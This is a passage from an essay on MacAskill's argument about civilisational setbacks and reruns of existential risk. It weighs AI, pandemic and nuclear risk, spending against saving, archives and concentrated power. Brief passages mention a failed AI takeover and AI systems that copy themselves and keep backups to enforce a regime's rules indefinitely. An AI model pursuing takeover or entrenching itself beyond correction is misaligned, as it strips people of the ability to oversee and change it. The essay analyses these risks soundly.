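MacAskill's first conclusion is that dangers other than AI matter more than people tend to think. To test this, the table below shows how many percentage points the chance of eventual failure falls when each danger is cut by a tenth in the present run only. It uses Ord's estimates of the direct risk, a total first-run risk of 17%, and MacAskill's illustrative chances of a setback, which are 10% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The last row replaces that 5% with the 0.45% implied by Ord's comments.

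| Danger cut by a tenth | Ignoring setbacks | Including setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Nuclear war (5% chance of a setback) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear war (0.45% chance of a setback) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When setbacks are allowed, reducing AI risk is still worth the most, but the gap is smaller. It is worth twice as much as reducing pandemic risk, down from three times. It is worth about 11 times as much as reducing nuclear risk on MacAskill's numbers, or a little under 60 times on Ord's, down from 100. A funder would still need to find nuclear risk much cheaper to reduce than AI risk to favour working on it, but not by nearly as much as before.

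The table leaves out setbacks caused by AI. If a failed AI takeover had a 5% chance of wrecking civilisation, the AI row would gain about as much as the first nuclear row did. The figures for pandemics and nuclear war would be lower if surviving the first run showed that the danger was smaller than people feared. If the rerun risk were half the first-run risk, cutting pandemics by a tenth would be worth about 0.4 points.

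Some people already cared about these catastrophes for other reasons. One reader told MacAskill that the possibility of a rerun changed their priorities very little, because a big war before advanced AI arrived could make societies worse at handling it. Thorstad reports another argument, from the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. If birth rates stay low and few people remain to be born, a war or famine in the coming decades might reduce future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Neither argument requires civilisation to lose a hundred years of technology, so both would hold even if q is tiny.

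### Spending now or saving

People who see the arrival of advanced AI as the decisive danger usually want to spend charitable money before then. MacAskill replies that charitable spending will still be useful afterwards if setbacks remain possible. He thinks this makes it more reasonable to put some of the money into endowments and other institutions designed to last.

With p at 17% and q at 10%, reducing p by one percentage point is worth as much as reducing q by 6.4 points. Money kept until after the transition can reduce only q, so keeping it is worthwhile only if it will take more than 6.4 times as many points off q as it could take off p today. An endowment that earned 5% a year after inflation would need about 38 years to grow by that factor. Keeping the money could also be worthwhile if nobody else were working to prevent setbacks, since the first efforts would then be cheap.

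One reader doubted that money would be scarce by then, because safely aligned AI would probably create enormous wealth, and a fund saved from the 2020s would add very little to it. The reader added that a collapse that destroyed this new wealth would presumably destroy the savings too. The second point doesn't apply to money spent on preventing the collapse, but the first seems strong. Saving makes sense mainly for donors who expect rich people and governments to neglect the danger after the transition.

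At MacAskill's numbers, the possibility of reruns has a negligible effect on arguments for concentrating on the present period, although the same reader thought it weakened them because humanity might get several attempts. Reducing the present run's risk by one percentage point is still worth 98% of what it would be worth if there could be no second run.

### What archives could achieve

An archive of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe in a rerun, but not p or q, so it is useful only if civilisation survives the first run and then suffers a setback. With p at 17% and q at 10%, the chance of that is about 8%. If the archive reduced the rerun risk from 17% to 5%, it would lower the chance of eventual failure by one percentage point.

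An archive might not do that, because survivors might not find it, need it or believe it. If the archive has a 1 in 20 chance of working, it is worth 0.05 points, about as much as lowering the present risk from AI from 10% to 9.95%. Even a 1 in 200 chance might justify printing a few hundred papers and storing them in several places.

The case for an archive is the best supported of MacAskill's conclusions, because an archive costs so little that even a small benefit would justify it. An archive is also meant to survive the collapse, which avoids the main weakness of most other work. The simulation by Blanco and colleagues can't test the idea, because technology doesn't affect collapse or recovery in it.

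The largest doubt is whether a special effort to preserve the knowledge would add anything. Readers who expect ordinary books and copied files to survive think it would get through anyway. One reader had already made a collection that people can download and keep offline, but hadn't updated it for a couple of years. Another suggested adding a record of the most important safety papers each year. A digital collection would help after a mild setback, but the knowledge would need to be on paper, microfilm or metal to survive the deeper collapses that MacAskill describes.

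MacAskill also favours refuges, which are secure, well-supplied sites where people could wait out a catastrophe. Refuges cost far more than an archive, but the people inside would keep practical skills that nobody has written down. Refuges might also stop some catastrophes from killing everyone.

### One power or several

*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a way to weigh the lower q that MacAskill expects under one trusted coalition against the possible costs. It divides the value of an action x, compared with a baseline b of doing nothing useful, into two parts:

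(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action's existential impact comes from changing P, and its trajectory impact comes from changing K.

Suppose that p is 17% and that rule by one coalition would cut q from 10% to 5%. The chance of avoiding eventual catastrophe would rise from 81.5% to 82.3%. If the coalition also made the surviving future 1% less valuable, perhaps by suppressing some ways of life, the loss would cancel the gain. But if p were 20% and the coalition cut q from 50% to 25%, the chance would rise from 67% to 75%, and the coalition would be worth having even if it lowered the value of the future by as much as 11%.

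MacAskill presents the argument as only slightly favouring concentrated power, and with his illustrative values it cannot favour it more strongly. The argument also depends on the coalition being able to take charge peacefully, which some of his readers doubt.

The loss of value might also be permanent, because a coalition with AI systems to enforce its rules could make its mistakes last as long as its protection. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how such systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, they could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare themselves with the originals to check that their goals had not changed.

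### A different civilisation afterwards

The people who rebuild after a setback may have different values and may build a better or worse future than we would have. With a rerun risk of 17%, a setback after the AI transition does 17% as much lasting harm as extinction if the rebuilt civilisation's future is as good as ours would have been. If that future is 20% less valuable, the figure doubles to about 34%. If it is 20% more valuable, the figure falls to almost zero, because an 83% chance of a future worth 1.2 is nearly as good as a certain future worth 1.

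A fairly modest change in values can therefore matter as much as all the risk from facing the same dangers again. MacAskill suspects that, for many plausible numbers, a setback's effect on the quality of the future is at least as large as its effect on risk. But he doesn't know whether the effect on quality makes setbacks worse or better, and so far his reasons for thinking a rebuilt world would be less free are weak.

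*Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* considers a nuclear winter that follows a war over the race to build superintelligent AI. It argues that people have been too quick to assume democracy would be lost, and that we should be quite unsure whether the recovered world would have better or worse values. Whether it is worth sabotaging a rival country's AI project, for example, depends partly on what sort of world would follow a war, because sabotage could allow more time for safety research but also increase the risk of escalation. The essay also suggests storing works of moral philosophy in libraries built to survive a collapse.

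Some people doubt that any change in values would matter for so long. They think that the effects of even dictatorships and world wars eventually fade and that only extinction has lasting effects, a view *Beyond Existential Risk* calls persistence skepticism. If they are right, a rebuilt civilisation's future would be as good as ours in the long run, but the survivors would still have to face the danger again. We would therefore keep the 17% and drop only the adjustment for values.

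The article rejects this view because it thinks values and institutions may well become permanent this century. One reader of MacAskill's draft noted that a setback would then repeat the danger of locking in a bad future as well as that of catastrophe. Suppose that 70% of runs that avoid catastrophe lead to a free world, and 30% lead to a lasting dictatorship whose future is worth 60% as much. Runs that avoid catastrophe are then worth 88% of a free future on average. If a rerun has a 17% risk of catastrophe, its expected value is 73% of a free future. A setback would therefore lower the expected value of a free world's future from 100% to 73%, but raise that of a dictatorship's future from 60% to 73%.

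That improvement requires the collapse to destroy the regime. If the regime depended on AI systems with backups in many places, those systems might be among the few things that survived.
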